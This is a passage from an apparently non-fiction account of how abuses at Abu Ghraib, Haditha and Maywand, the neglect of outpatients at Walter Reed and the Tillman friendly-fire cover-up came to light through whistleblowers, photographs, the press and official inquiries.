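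Wisdom and Sheridan had reported the abuse to people who were responsible for the guards and would have to answer for any scandal. Darby went to detectives outside the battalion and gave them much more evidence. The photographs showed the guards' faces, so an agent could ask a suspect about the picture in front of them rather than about a prisoner's allegation. Several suspects confessed in full.

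The pictures also showed human pyramids and other acts that no policy covered and nobody could pass off as procedure. Salon's *Introduction* pointed out that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved forced nudity, dogs and stress positions for some prisoners in the "war on terror". Officers at Abu Ghraib may therefore have seen nothing irregular in the naked men whom the Red Cross described to them.

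*A Scandal Breaks* suggests a less admirable motive for the Army's response. Soldiers had been passing the photographs from computer to computer, and the Army could see that they might already be on the internet. This motive is plausible, but it is an inference from how quickly the Army moved.

A case from eight months earlier makes it doubtful that photographs were essential. On 12 May 2003, soldiers at Camp Bucca in southern Iraq told the brigade's commanders that four military police from another company had abused newly arrived prisoners. The four belonged to the 320th Battalion, which later ran the guard force at Abu Ghraib. The CID investigated and found that they had kicked and beaten the prisoners, and the officer who reviewed the evidence recommended a court-martial for all four. Major General Antonio Taguba described the case in his later report on the brigade without mentioning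 any pictures.

The Army could act on witness accounts alone when the witnesses were American soldiers and commanders brought in detectives. Wisdom's complaint might have been enough if the person who received it had called the CID. With Darby's disc of photographs, an investigation no longer depended on the guards' superiors deciding to call the CID.

### From the press notice to the broadcast

The American command announced the investigation on 16 January in a single paragraph that referred to "reported incidents of detainee abuse" at a coalition facility but did not name the prison or mention photographs. The New York Times gave the announcement 367 words on page 7. A database search found nothing about it in The Washington Post or USA Today. Leonard Downie, the Post's executive editor, told Ricchiardi that the military had made the paragraph "as innocent-sounding as possible", but other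 editors admitted they should have pursued the story.

On 31 January the Army appointed Taguba to conduct a command investigation of Karpinski's brigade. His team reviewed about 50 statements that the CID had collected, interviewed officers and soldiers, and briefed his superior on 3 March. *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses". It also found that interrogators had asked the guards to prepare prisoners for questioning, contrary to what Ryder had believed. Taguba left the photographs out of his report because of their sensitivity and the coming prosecutions. The Army classified the report as secret, and on 20 March charged six low-ranking soldiers.

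The photographs reached CBS partly through the uncle of one of the accused. The New York Times reported in May 2004 that Bill Lawson, the uncle of Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick, believed the Army was making his nephew a scapegoat. Lawson wrote to 17 members of Congress and got almost no response. He then contacted the website of David Hackworth, a retired colonel, which led him to *60 Minutes II*. Like Ron Ridenhour in 1969, Lawson tried Congress before the press, but Ridenhour's letters had started an investigation.

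CBS told the Pentagon on 12 April that it was about to broadcast the photographs. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the anchorman Dan Rather and asked him to wait, because the pictures could provoke violence against American troops and endanger hostages. CBS held the story for two weeks, until it learned that other journalists were about to publish. It showed the photographs on 28 April. Two days later The New Yorker posted an article by Seymour Hersh, who had broken the My Lai story. Hersh gave details from Taguba's secret report and began to ask how far up the chain of command responsibility for the guards' actions went.

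On 11 May Rumsfeld told Pentagon staff that "the military, not the media" had discovered the abuse. He was right about the investigation, since the Army had confessions three months before the CBS broadcast. But he was taking credit for a discovery that several soldiers had tried to bring about in 2003. The Army had also told the public almost nothing, and the most senior officer in his department had asked CBS to delay its broadcast.

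### What happened to Darby?

The suspects kept their weapons and could move freely around the prison for almost a month after Darby reported them. He slept with a cocked pistol under his pillow. The CID kept its promise not to name him, and when The New Yorker named him, nobody around him in Iraq seemed to notice.

Defense Secretary Rumsfeld then praised Darby by name, in testimony to Congress, for alerting the authorities. Darby was eating in a mess hall with the hearing on television, and his whole unit knew within four hours. He had feared violence but found that he had support.

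People in Cumberland were much more hostile. The commander of the local veterans' post told CBS News that Darby's actions were "borderline traitor". The town held a vigil for the unit, including the accused, but not for him. Callers threatened his wife, and relatives on both sides of the family turned against them. The Army flew Darby home early and told him he could probably never go back to Cumberland, because it had found in a security assessment that somebody could shoot into his house from the road. He and his wife lived on a base with bodyguards for about six months, then moved somewhere they would not disclose.

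Darby had asked for anonymity, but Rumsfeld, the head of the department he had reported to, revealed his identity. Rumsfeld presumably meant to honour him, and the disclosure was not a reprisal by the Army, which protected him. Darby had also never wanted the pictures to reach the media, but he still said he would report the abuse again.

### Haeberle's film and the Haditha photographs

Darby's disc brought quick results, but photographs of two massacres stayed in military hands for months or years. Sergeant Ronald Haeberle, an Army photographer, went into My Lai 4 with Charlie Company in March 1968. He shot black-and-white film with Army equipment and colour film with his own camera. He handed in the black-and-white film, which showed little more than an ordinary operation, and kept the colour film, which showed the bodies. After leaving the Army, he showed the colour slides in talks to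 civic groups in Ohio, but no inquiry followed.

Haeberle gave Army detectives copies of his photographs in August 1969, after Colonel Wilson had established that a massacre had taken place. The Cleveland Plain Dealer printed the pictures that November, and Life magazine soon ran them in colour. They made it almost impossible to argue that the victims were enemy soldiers, but they could not prove who had fired. In 2009 Haeberle told the Plain Dealer that he had destroyed pictures of soldiers killing people.

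At Haditha, in western Iraq, Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians on 19 November 2005 after a roadside bomb killed a Marine. Within hours, other Marines photographed the dead, including women and children in their homes. The next day a Marine press release blamed the bomb for 15 civilian deaths and said that Marines had shot eight insurgents. The Marines' commanders ordered no criminal investigation.

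Taher Thabet, an Iraqi journalism student, filmed the scene the next day, and an Iraqi human rights group gave the video to Time. In January 2006 its reporter Tim McGirk took the evidence to the military in Baghdad, which began an inquiry and soon found that Marines, not the bomb, had killed the civilians. Time published its article in March, so the effective inquiry started before the story was public, but only because a journalist had asked questions. The Marine Corps charged eight men, none of whom was convicted of killing anyone. The squad leader pleaded guilty in 2012 to negligent dereliction of duty and served no prison time.

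The public saw very little of the Marines' own photographs. General Michael Hagee, a former head of the Marine Corps, said in a 2014 oral history interview that he was proud of keeping them from the press, and contrasted this with Abu Ghraib. Reporters for The New Yorker's podcast *In the Dark* sued for the photographs. Two Iraqi men who had lost relatives collected 17 signatures from other families who wanted them released, to counter the argument that publication would hurt the victims' families. The magazine published ten of the photographs in August 2024, nearly 19 years after the killings.

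These cases suggest that photographs lead an institution to act only once they reach a detective or an outsider whom the unit does not control. The guards at Abu Ghraib had been swapping theirs for weeks before that happened, and soldiers who murdered Afghan civilians in Maywand district in 2010 also photographed their victims.

### What the pictures proved

At Abu Ghraib, the photographs lent credibility to detainees whom the Army might otherwise have ignored. Taguba accepted the statements of 13 detainees, who described threats of rape, beatings with a chair and other abuse. He cited the clarity of their statements and the support of other witnesses, not the photographs. But Iraqis had been telling Amnesty and the Associated Press similar stories for months, and it is hard to believe that he would have listened to the detainees so readily if his investigators had not already seen the photographs.

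Editors needed the pictures for a similar reason. Loren Jenkins, the foreign editor of National Public Radio, said his reporters had all heard about mistreatment but could not verify it: "It took the pictures to say, 'This is undeniable.'" The pictures also kept the story in the news. By late May the Los Angeles Times had put it on the front page on 26 of the previous 28 days, according to Bill O'Reilly of Fox News, who thought this excessive. Readers of the Sacramento Bee had barely reacted to its written reports, but many were furious, mostly with the newspaper, when it printed a photograph of a guard holding a naked man on a leash.

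However, the photographs showed the guards, not the people giving them instructions. Of the 279 photographs in the Army archive that Salon published in 2006, 173 came from Graner's camera. Davis testified that Graner had complained that interrogators asked him to do things but never put the requests in writing. A Pentagon panel under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, reported that soldiers had also committed abuses during interrogations, which nobody photographed. Defense Department officials (2004) explained that Taguba had examined the military police brigade and two other generals the intelligence brigade. Those inquiries had to rely mainly on documents and testimony.

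Photographs can mislead by what they leave out. Manadel al-Jamadi died while a CIA officer was interrogating him, but a viewer who saw the pictures of guards grinning beside his corpse might assume that they had killed him. The authorities ruled his death a homicide but prosecuted nobody from the CIA.

Punishment fell mostly on the people the photographs incriminated. By March 2006 the Army had prosecuted nine enlisted soldiers and reprimanded eight officers, including Karpinski. It later court-martialled one officer, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan, who had run the interrogation centre. The court cleared him of responsibility for the abuse and convicted him only of disobeying an order not to discuss the investigation, a conviction the Army later threw out. Rank only partly explains this pattern. General George Fay, who investigated the intelligence brigade, concluded that Graner's group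 had taken most of the pictures for their own amusement, so prosecutors would have had a strong case against those guards under any policy. They had no comparable evidence against anyone who had encouraged the guards.

Governments can also withhold photographs. In 2009 President Obama agreed to release more photographs of detainee abuse but then changed his mind, and Congress passed a law allowing the defense secretary to withhold them. The Pentagon released 198 in 2016, and a court let it withhold the rest. The Pentagon argued, as Myers had to CBS, that the images would endanger troops. This argument has some merit, but it gets stronger as the abuse gets worse, so the pictures the public has most reason to see are the easiest to withhold.

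### Forged and doubtful pictures

On 1 May 2004, three days after the CBS broadcast, Britain's Daily Mirror published fake photographs that appeared to show soldiers of the Queen's Lancashire Regiment abusing an Iraqi prisoner. The British Army showed that the truck in the pictures was a type it had never sent to Iraq, and the newspaper dismissed its editor. Yet soldiers of the same regiment really had beaten a prisoner, Baha Mousa, who died in their custody in September 2003. According to an account on ReliefWeb, Amnesty raised his death with the Ministry of Defence that October, and the ministry answered that military police were investigating. His case had been in official correspondence for months when the fake photographs went straight to the front page.

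Genuine pictures can also mislead. In March 2006 The New York Times identified the hooded man on the box, the best-known figure from Abu Ghraib, as Ali Shalal Qaissi. Army records showed that guards had photographed Qaissi that night, but that the man on the box was someone else.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in 2019 that convincing fakes would also help people caught on genuine recordings, who could dismiss the recordings as forgeries. They called this the "liar's dividend". In a 2024 paper, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea on more than 15,000 Americans, using scandals about politicians. Politicians who falsely called the stories misinformation won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but the claim had little effect on people who had watched it on video. Those results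 fit Abu Ghraib, where pictures were much harder to ignore than written reports. But the researchers collected their data before realistic artificial video became cheap, and an army may be more or less believable than a politician.

Investigators have responded by paying more attention to where a file came from. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published a protocol for preserving the original file, recording everyone who handles it and checking it against other evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied heavily on videos of executions posted on social media. Gunmen killed him in 2021, before the videos could be tested at trial.

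The Army had little difficulty authenticating the Abu Ghraib photographs, because it had seized a laptop and discs and some of the guards had confessed. The New York Times had only copies, and on the night of the CBS broadcast its editors could not confirm they were genuine, so they waited a day before printing them.

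## Why did earlier warnings about Walter Reed and the Maywand killings change nothing?

Early warnings did not stop the neglect of wounded soldiers at Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington or the murders of civilians in Maywand, a district of southern Afghanistan. From 2003, commanders at Walter Reed heard that soldiers were languishing there after leaving the wards, but the Army made only piecemeal changes until The Washington Post described the neglect in February 2007. In February 2010, a soldier's father telephoned an Army base to say that men in his son's platoon in Maywand had murdered a civilian and were planning to kill another. Two more Afghans died before Army detectives learned of the murders from a soldier whose comrades had beaten him for complaining about hashish.

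### Who knew about Walter Reed?

Soldiers on Walter Reed's wards received excellent care. The trouble began when they became outpatients, who no longer needed a hospital bed but were still having treatment or waiting for the Army to decide whether to keep them and what disability pay they deserved. The war in Iraq raised the number of outpatients from about 100 to a peak of 872 in the summer of 2005. The hospital's commander later admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq wounded overwhelmed Walter Reed, chief says* that the sergeants and case managers who kept track of them had each been responsible for 125 patients.

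Soon after the Iraq war began, Steve Robinson, who worked for a veterans' group, ran into Kevin Kiley, the general then commanding Walter Reed, in the headquarters foyer. Robinson said he told Kiley that soldiers in the barracks were "drinking themselves to death", sharing drugs and going without care. Kiley, he said, referred him to a sergeant major. On New Year's Day 2005, Corporal Jeremy Harper, a 19-year-old outpatient with post-traumatic stress disorder, died of alcohol poisoning in his room.

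*Walter Reed complaints not new*, by Hull and Priest, is the source of Robinson's account and describes several other warnings. Beverly Young, the wife of Representative Bill Young of Florida, complained to Kiley several times, once after finding a soldier lying in urine. Her husband said commanders rebuffed or ignored him, and in 2004 the couple began visiting the wounded elsewhere. Bill Young chaired the House committee that approves military spending until January 2005, so he could have put much more pressure on the Army than he did by complaining to the hospital.

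Complaints also came up at meetings for staff and soldiers, and several inspector general reports described the state of the buildings. General Kenneth Farmer, who succeeded Kiley at Walter Reed, said he knew about the outpatients' problems and discussed many of them with Kiley, by then his superior as the Army's surgeon general. When Farmer left in 2006, "reviews and discussions" were still under way.

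Some of this was public. Mark Benjamin had reported in 2003 that injured soldiers in Georgia were waiting for doctors in squalid barracks. Early in 2005 he began a series for Salon about Walter Reed, and in January 2006 a doctor there told him that the staff were "overwhelmed in terms of resources". A House committee also investigated.

These warnings had some effect. Major General George Weightman, who took over from Farmer, said he had reduced each sergeant's load to about 30 patients and hired more people to help with disability claims. But in November 2006 two outpatients left the hospital grounds at night and died in a high-speed crash. The driver was not supposed to leave the grounds because he had failed a drug test.

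### Four months among the outpatients

Dana Priest and Anne Hull of The Washington Post spent more than four months visiting outpatients at Walter Reed without the hospital's knowledge or permission, so they saw parts of it that official visitors missed. President Bush and members of Congress regularly toured Ward 57, the amputee unit, where conditions were very good. The reporters also interviewed families and staff. Many agreed to be named, but others feared that the Army would punish them for complaining.

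The first of the articles, which the Pulitzer Prizes website reproduces, ran on 18 February 2007. It began by describing Building 18, a former hotel outside the gates that housed outpatients among mould, mouse droppings and cockroaches. Specialist Jeremy Duncan, who had come back from Iraq with a broken neck, could see the bathtub on the floor above through a rotted hole over his shower.

Most of the article was about administration. Staff Sergeant John Daniel Shannon, who had lost an eye and part of his skull to a rifle round, left the ward with a map and instructions to find his own room. He had appointments for two weeks and then heard nothing. When he called around, he reached a case manager he had never met, who asked where he had been. A typical soldier had to file 22 documents with eight different commands, and few of the 16 computer systems that processed them could exchange information.

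The second article, published the next day, described families living for months in a hotel on the hospital grounds while they argued with the Army about disability pay. Corporal Dell McLeod could no longer count out change after a steel truck door hit him on the head, but Army doctors suggested he might simply have been slow at school.

According to Salon's *The long-term wounds of Walter Reed*, William Winkenwerder, the Pentagon's senior health official, said the news had caught him "completely by surprise". Kiley, who lived across the street from Building 18, said its problems "weren't serious and there weren't a lot of them".

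On 1 March the Army dismissed Weightman, and its civilian secretary, Francis Harvey, temporarily put Kiley back in charge of the hospital. The next day Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced Harvey to resign. Kiley, under pressure, asked to retire about ten days later. Weightman was probably the least to blame of the three, since he had held his post for only about seven months and had cut caseloads.

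### What the leaders should have known

Gates also appointed nine outsiders, led by two former secretaries of the Army, to investigate. In April the Independent Review Group's *Rehabilitative Care and Administrative Processes at Walter Reed Army Medical Center* (2007) concluded that the hospital's leaders "should have been aware of poor living conditions and administrative hurdles" and had not given solutions proper priority. The group acknowledged that many of its findings were "not new", because earlier government reports had identified the same problems.

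The group blamed a "perfect storm" of pressures that arrived with the wounded:

- **Closure.** In 2005 the government decided to close Walter Reed by 2011. The Army told bases on the closure list to postpone building projects, skilled staff left, and at least one senior official was spending more than 30% of his working time on the move.
- **Outsourcing.** In 2000 the hospital began a competition to decide whether a private company should take over maintenance and clerical work. It lasted almost seven years. The government's bid first appeared to be $7 million cheaper than the contractor's and then, after a recalculation, $7 million dearer. Meanwhile, the uncertainty drove workers away.
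- **Disability rules.** The Pentagon let each service adapt the guidelines for rating injuries, and the written guidance on brain injury was out of date.

The decision to close Walter Reed and the other pressures on the hospital explain why it was short of staff and repairs in 2006, but not why Kiley sent Robinson to a sergeant major in 2003. Robinson, the Youngs and Benjamin had all given their warnings before the closure decision.

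Caseloads show the effect of publicity most clearly. After Weightman's improvements, case managers for active-duty outpatients still had about 50 patients each, according to the Independent Review Group. By March 2007, after the Army brought in more nurses, they had 17 each. Walter Reed therefore fits the strong form of the claim that institutions act only after exposure.

### Why did Salon's reports have so little effect?

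Benjamin had described overloaded doctors and the fight over disability pay two years before the Post did. The Post's stories had more detail and pictures by its photographer, Michel du Cille, and nearly everyone in Congress and the Pentagon read the paper. Building 18 probably helped too, because its mouldy walls were easier to understand than the workings of a disability board.

Democrats had also taken control of Congress in January 2007 and had a strong political incentive to hold hearings about a Republican administration's treatment of the wounded. Gates had replaced Donald Rumsfeld as defense secretary two months before the articles appeared, so he could punish officials for failures that were not his own.

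One case isn't enough to separate these influences, but Gates's arrival looks decisive for the dismissals. Harvey read the same articles and put the general who had received the earliest known complaints back in charge of the hospital. Under a defense secretary who accepted that decision, the Post's reporting might have led to little more than repairs to Building 18.

Officials preferred to discuss those repairs. General Richard Cody, the Army's second most senior officer, promised to oversee the work personally and to give the building a better name. Robinson told Salon that officials were happy to talk about mice and mould because they could clean them up. McLeod's wife, Annette, made the same complaint: "The building is not the issue." The Independent Review Group, however, addressed the larger problem and called for a complete overhaul of the disability system.

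### The first Maywand killing

The soldiers who killed civilians in Maywand belonged to a platoon of the 5th Stryker Brigade, based at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. On 15 January 2010 Corporal Jeremy Morlock threw a grenade at Gul Mudin, an unarmed boy of about 15 working in a field, and Morlock and Private Andrew Holmes shot him. They claimed Mudin had attacked them. Staff Sergeant Calvin Gibbs, a squad leader, had been telling the men how easily they could stage such a killing.

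The first warning came from Afghans. Rolling Stone's *The Kill Team*, which drew on the Army's investigative files, reported that an elder working in the field where Mudin was killed immediately accused the soldiers. Within days, Mudin's uncle came to the base with 20 villagers and spent four hours telling Lieutenant Colonel David Abrahams, the battalion's second-in-command, that children had seen the soldiers kill the boy. The battalion had the soldiers questioned again, but Abrahams found "no inconsistencies in their story" and the inquiry ended. Colonel Henderson's inquiry into My Lai had ended in much the same way, after he questioned Medina's men.

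Specialist Adam Winfield, 21, had not witnessed the shooting but knew that his comrades had staged it. That day he sent his parents in Florida a Facebook message saying that something had happened and he needed "to be secretive about this". On 14 February he told them that members of his unit had killed an innocent farmer and planned to kill someone else and leave an AK-47 rifle beside the body. He said almost everyone in the platoon knew about the killing. According to CBS News' *U.S. Soldier Tried to Warn of Civilian Murders*, he asked his parents to call an Army hotline because he was afraid that somebody would overhear him if he called himself. Winfield's lawyer said that Gibbs had already stopped Winfield on his way to see a chaplain and warned him to keep quiet.

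### The father's calls

Christopher Winfield, a former Marine, started making calls that day, a Sunday. He later said he had left messages on a Defense Department hotline and with CID detectives at Lewis-McChord, and had spoken to a sergeant in the base's operations centre.

The family's phone records support only part of this account. Cole, Martinez and Schone (2010), in *Army Says Parents of Soldier Never Called Inspector General*, found calls to four numbers at the base, including the CID, and one to an investigations number at CIA headquarters. The Army said that Winfield had mistakenly called another agency's inspector general. It also said he had reached the CID's line but left no message and had not followed a prompt to a 24-hour military police desk. A frightened parent could easily make these mistakes, but because of them the sergeant was probably the only person in the Army who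 heard the warning that day.

Winfield talked to Staff Sergeant James Michael Beck for about 12 minutes. HeraldNet's *Soldier's dad reported plot, staff sergeant says* (2011) describes Beck's statement to investigators, in which he confirmed that Winfield had told him of one murder and plans for more. Beck told nobody and wrote nothing in the duty log, because there was no standard procedure for reporting misconduct that came in by telephone "from unofficial sources". He assured Winfield that the chain of command would deal with the offenders if Winfield's son reported them. Winfield also remembered being told that his son could keep his head down until he came home, but Beck's statement did not mention that advice.

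Winfield did not name Gibbs, but he gave his own son's name, which would have been enough to identify the platoon. Soon afterwards Adam asked his father to stop, fearing what would happen if officials began asking questions. On 22 February Gibbs shot Marach Agha and left an AK-47 beside him. Gibbs said the rifle had jammed when Agha tried to fire it. Another sergeant found it worked perfectly and told his lieutenant, but nobody followed up.

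On 2 May, Gibbs, Morlock and Adam Winfield killed Mullah Allah Dad, a cleric. Winfield's lawyer, Eric Montalvo, argued that Agha and Allah Dad would both have lived if the Army had acted on the warning calls. This is uncertain for Agha, who died only eight days after the calls. The argument is much more persuasive for Allah Dad, because investigators would have had eleven weeks before his death.

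### Stoner's complaint

Around midnight on 5 May, Private Justin Stoner complained to the sergeant on duty that soldiers kept smoking hashish in his room. He worried that the smell would get him into trouble. He became upset and added that he and others had "executed a local national". He hadn't planned to report a murder, and he had reason to keep quiet, because in January he had passed along a rifle magazine that soldiers planted near the body of another unarmed man. The sergeant thought that Stoner needed someone to talk to, and didn't report the killing. He promised to keep the drug complaint confidential.

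By the next day the whole platoon knew that Stoner had complained. Gibbs and six others beat him, avoiding his face so the bruises would not show. Gibbs and Morlock came back later, threw two severed fingers on the floor and threatened to kill him.

A physician's assistant saw the welts when she examined Stoner the following day, and Army investigators soon questioned him about the assault. When he mentioned the fingers, they asked where Gibbs had got them. Stoner told them that the platoon had killed innocent people, and gave them names, places and dates. Morlock then confessed on video and told investigators where to find the fingers.

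By then, two duty sergeants, one in Washington state and one in Afghanistan, had heard about murders and told nobody. Stoner's second account succeeded because he gave it to detectives who were already investigating a crime and had his visible injuries as evidence. They were interviewing him because soldiers in his platoon had beaten him to keep him quiet.

### Twitty's review, the trials and the photographs

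The Army charged five soldiers with murder in June 2010 and announced the charges in *Soldiers charged in Afghan killings* (2010). The Winfields' calls became public in September, when the family spoke to reporters. The detectives therefore had the main facts well before the press did, and no journalist had prompted them.

Brigadier General Stephen Twitty then examined whether the brigade's leadership had contributed to the crimes. He interviewed 86 people and wrote a 532-page report, which the Army kept secret. The magazine Der Spiegel was the first to disclose it, according to KNKX's *German news agency obtains secret 5th Stryker Brigade report*. Military Times reported that Twitty described a brigade in turmoil under Colonel Harry Tunnell, who openly rejected the official strategy of protecting Afghan civilians and quarrelled with his superiors. The brigade's pre-deployment training centre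 had almost refused to certify it. Twitty wrote that Tunnell's neglect of inspections and drug tests "may have helped create an environment in which misconduct could occur", but found no evidence that his leadership had caused the murders.

If Tunnell had still been in command, Twitty would have recommended removing him. He recommended letters of reprimand or milder criticism for at least eight others, including five officers. His conclusion that Tunnell's leadership did not cause the killings is reasonable, since other platoons under the same colonel did not form murder gangs, and Tunnell was known for investigating possible breaches of the rules on shooting. But poor leadership can delay discovery. About 15 soldiers in the platoon allegedly smoked hashish regularly, and proper drug testing might have led detectives to them months before Stoner complained.

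Four of the five men charged with murder were convicted of crimes over the killings, and the Army dropped its case against the fifth in 2012. Gibbs was sentenced to life with the possibility of parole, Morlock to 24 years, Holmes to seven and Winfield to three (Jenks, *Correspondents' Reports*, 2011). An Army court upheld Gibbs's conviction in 2018, and he then sued in federal court (Army Times, *Soldier convicted in triple combat murder case takes lawsuit to federal court*, 2020). In all, 11 soldiers were convicted, several of them for beating Stoner, but no officer was charged.

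Winfield pleaded guilty to manslaughter. He said he had aimed away from Allah Dad, but in an earlier taped interview he had said only that he did not know whether his bullets had killed the man. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldier pleads guilty to manslaughter in Afghan's killing* (2011) quoted a prosecutor who said Winfield could have gone to "any level of leadership". The Army had tried to keep evidence of his family's warnings out of his trial, calling it irrelevant hearsay. By 2012 another prosecutor was recommending early release because Winfield had tried to blow the whistle and had testified against Gibbs. HeraldNet's *Army denies clemency in 2010 'thrill kill' case* reported that the base commander refused without giving a reason.

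Winfield was guilty of taking part in a killing, and he had eleven weeks to try reporting again. But the first prosecutor made reporting sound much easier than it was. The Army had already failed to act on one warning from Winfield, and the platoon's treatment of Stoner showed that Winfield's fear was realistic.

The soldiers had taken scores of photographs of dead Afghans. From May 2010 the Army confiscated computers and sent agents to soldiers' and relatives' homes in America to collect copies. Der Spiegel still obtained some and published them in March 2011, and the Army apologised. Rolling Stone printed more a few days later.

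The investigation was already ten months old when the photographs appeared, but they raised the question of whether it had gone far enough. One showed two dead men tied together beside a road but, as at Abu Ghraib, the picture could not establish who was responsible. An anonymous soldier told Rolling Stone that another platoon had killed them, while the Pentagon said the Taliban might have.

### A missing phone call and a missing owner

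The simple remedy for the most urgent failure at Maywand is that anyone on duty who hears an allegation of murder should log it and call the detectives. Martin Cook, an ethicist at the Naval War College, was sympathetic to Beck and said it would have been irregular for a relatively junior sergeant to call officers who could start an investigation. Montalvo replied that Beck would surely have logged a call about a fire or a burglary, and that judging the caller's credibility was not Beck's job. Montalvo has the better argument, because the CID had an office on Beck's base. The Army reviewed the centre's procedures and, according to Montalvo, punished Beck.

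That rule would not have helped Mudin's uncle, who reached a senior officer without result. It also would have done little for Walter Reed, where complaints regularly reached generals. The outpatients needed somebody with responsibility for the whole problem and money to spend on it. In September 2006 Joe Wilson, a social worker at the hospital, obtained a $30,000 grant to improve life in Building 18. A colleague held up most of the money because she feared that buying games equipment near Christmas would trigger an audit. In January Wilson resigned after learning that the money was no longer available and he would have to apply again.

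The Independent Review Group found that neither the hospital's commander nor the service secretaries had the authority to solve the hardest problems. Fixing the disability system required action by the defense secretary and Congress. This is a fair defence of Weightman, who as commander could not rewrite the rules on brain injuries, but it is a weaker excuse for the mould and mice in a 54-room building across the street from the surgeon general's house.

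## What did the families of Pat Tillman and Vanessa Guillén force into the open?

Christopher Winfield's phone calls did not stop the killings in Maywand. The Tillman and Guillén families did make the Army answer for its conduct, but only after they had lost someone. Pat Tillman's relatives forced it to explain why it had let them believe for five weeks that the enemy had shot him, when his commanders suspected his own platoon. Vanessa Guillén's relatives brought about an independent review of Fort Hood, the Texas base where a fellow soldier killed her. Both families exposed what the Army had done with the information it had, though neither discovered how the victim had died.

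### What Tillman's commanders knew

Tillman gave up a professional football career to enlist in 2002 and served in the same Army Ranger platoon as his brother Kevin. On 22 April 2004 the platoon split into two groups in eastern Afghanistan. The enemy ambushed the second group in a canyon, and Tillman's group climbed a ridge to help. As the second group drove out, soldiers in its lead vehicle saw muzzle flashes on the ridge and opened fire. They killed Tillman and an Afghan soldier beside him and wounded two other Americans.

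The Ranger next to Tillman gave the first warning that night, when he told his first sergeant that their own platoon had shot at them. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Matters Related to the Death of Corporal Patrick Tillman* (2007), the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Bailey, heard of it by about ten the next morning. He appointed a captain to investigate and told the regimental commander, Colonel Craig Nixon.

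Nixon then limited news of the suspected friendly fire to people he thought needed it. He said he wanted to give the family a reliable account before anything leaked. But he did not tell the clerks responsible for correcting casualty reports, so the official record still blamed enemy forces. Army rules required commanders to tell relatives when they suspected friendly fire. Every commander above Tillman testified that he had not known about this rule.

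The secrecy also hampered the autopsy. The medical examiner saw three bullet wounds close together in Tillman's forehead, which did not fit a long-range firefight, and asked the CID for help. The regiment's lawyer told the CID that the unit was investigating the death but did not mention friendly fire. Soldiers had meanwhile burned Tillman's uniform and body armour.

Bailey and Nixon wanted a medal ready for the memorial service and recommended Tillman for the Silver Star, which rewards gallantry against an enemy. The citation described "devastating enemy fire" and said he had inspired his men while mortally wounded, although his wounds would have killed him instantly. Two supporting statements were stamped "original signed", but the soldiers named on them denied signing them and pointed out false passages. The acting Army secretary, Les Brownlee, approved the award on 29 April without knowing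 that anyone suspected friendly fire.

That day Major General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the task force in Afghanistan, sent a confidential message to three generals. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Misleading Information from the Battlefield* (2008) reproduces it. McChrystal wrote that friendly fire had quite possibly killed Tillman and that the president might praise his heroism without knowing this. He wanted to prevent remarks that could cause embarrassment "if the circumstances of Corporal Tillman's death become public".

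McChrystal was trying to stop the country's leaders from repeating a falsehood, and he said he had assumed the family already knew. But his use of "if" suggests he thought the public might never find out, and he did not ask anyone to correct the medal papers.

One of the three generals, Philip Kensinger, represented the Army at the televised memorial service on 3 May. His deputy, Howard Yellen, recalled urging him beforehand to tell the family about the suspicion, because "bad news doesn't get better with time". Kensinger did not tell them, and a friend of Tillman's in the Navy SEALs gave a eulogy based on the false citation.

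Tillman's family learned the truth when it was becoming hard to hide. The platoon came home in late May, and Bailey realised that Kevin was starting to suspect something. Bailey told Kevin on 26 May, Tillman's widow the next day and his parents on 29 May. That day, the Saturday of a holiday weekend, Kensinger announced that Tillman had "probably" died from friendly fire. The military headquarters responsible for Afghanistan had asked for the word "probably", which the Army's investigators had not used.

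### Seven inquiries

The Army's basic account of the shooting hardly changed after the first investigation. Later inquiries focused increasingly on how the Army had handled Tillman's death, and each gave his family new reasons for distrust.

| Inquiry | Dates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Richard Scott, from Tillman's battalion | April–May 2004 | Did not visit the scene or preserve evidence; Nixon rejected his draft, and no complete copy survives |
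| Lieutenant Colonel Ralph Kauzlarich, Nixon's executive officer | May 2004 | Did not visit the scene; drew conclusions without evidence |
| Army Safety Center | October–December 2004 | Started almost six months late, after soldiers had destroyed most forensic evidence |
| Brigadier General Gary Jones, Kensinger's subordinate | November 2004–January 2005 | Interviewed 26 of the 40 surviving Rangers; accepted Kensinger's account of his own conduct |
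| Defense Department IG | 2005–March 2007 | Did not examine the defense secretary's role or trace who had altered the medal statements |
| CID | March 2006–March 2007 | Found too little evidence for charges and treated the shooting as an accident |
| General William Wallace | March–July 2007 | Reviewed the earlier findings and punished officers, but nobody above Kensinger |

Kauzlarich was a particularly poor choice, because he had edited the Silver Star citation less than two weeks before Nixon asked him to investigate. When Jones heard evidence that Kensinger might have misled him, the rules required him to tell someone senior to Kensinger, but he did not.

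Kevin Tillman told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in April 2007 that the first investigation had "disappeared into thin air" because its findings were unwelcome. Nixon said he had rejected it because it was incomplete and did not explain its conclusions. His explanation is plausible, since Kauzlarich also found that friendly fire had killed Tillman, but the family could not check it because the original was lost.

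### How the family kept the case open

Tillman's mother, Mary, at first accepted that accidents happen. The Army's handling of the case changed her mind, and her questions led Senator John McCain to meet Army officers and Brownlee in the autumn of 2004. McCain told The Seattle Times that Brownlee had promised to reopen the investigation (*Managing a "friendly-fire" death*, 2004), and Jones's inquiry followed. The overdue safety investigation also began after a question from the family.

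The Army gave the Tillmans a six-volume record of its investigations but withheld it from the press. According to The Nation's *Pattern of Deception Persists in Tillman's Death*, censors had blacked out one volume entirely. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Tillman's mother, Mary, spent days reading the files, calling members of Congress and trying to reach soldiers who had been there. His father, Patrick, had begun to doubt that the killing was accidental, asking, "Why do you need to hide an accident?"

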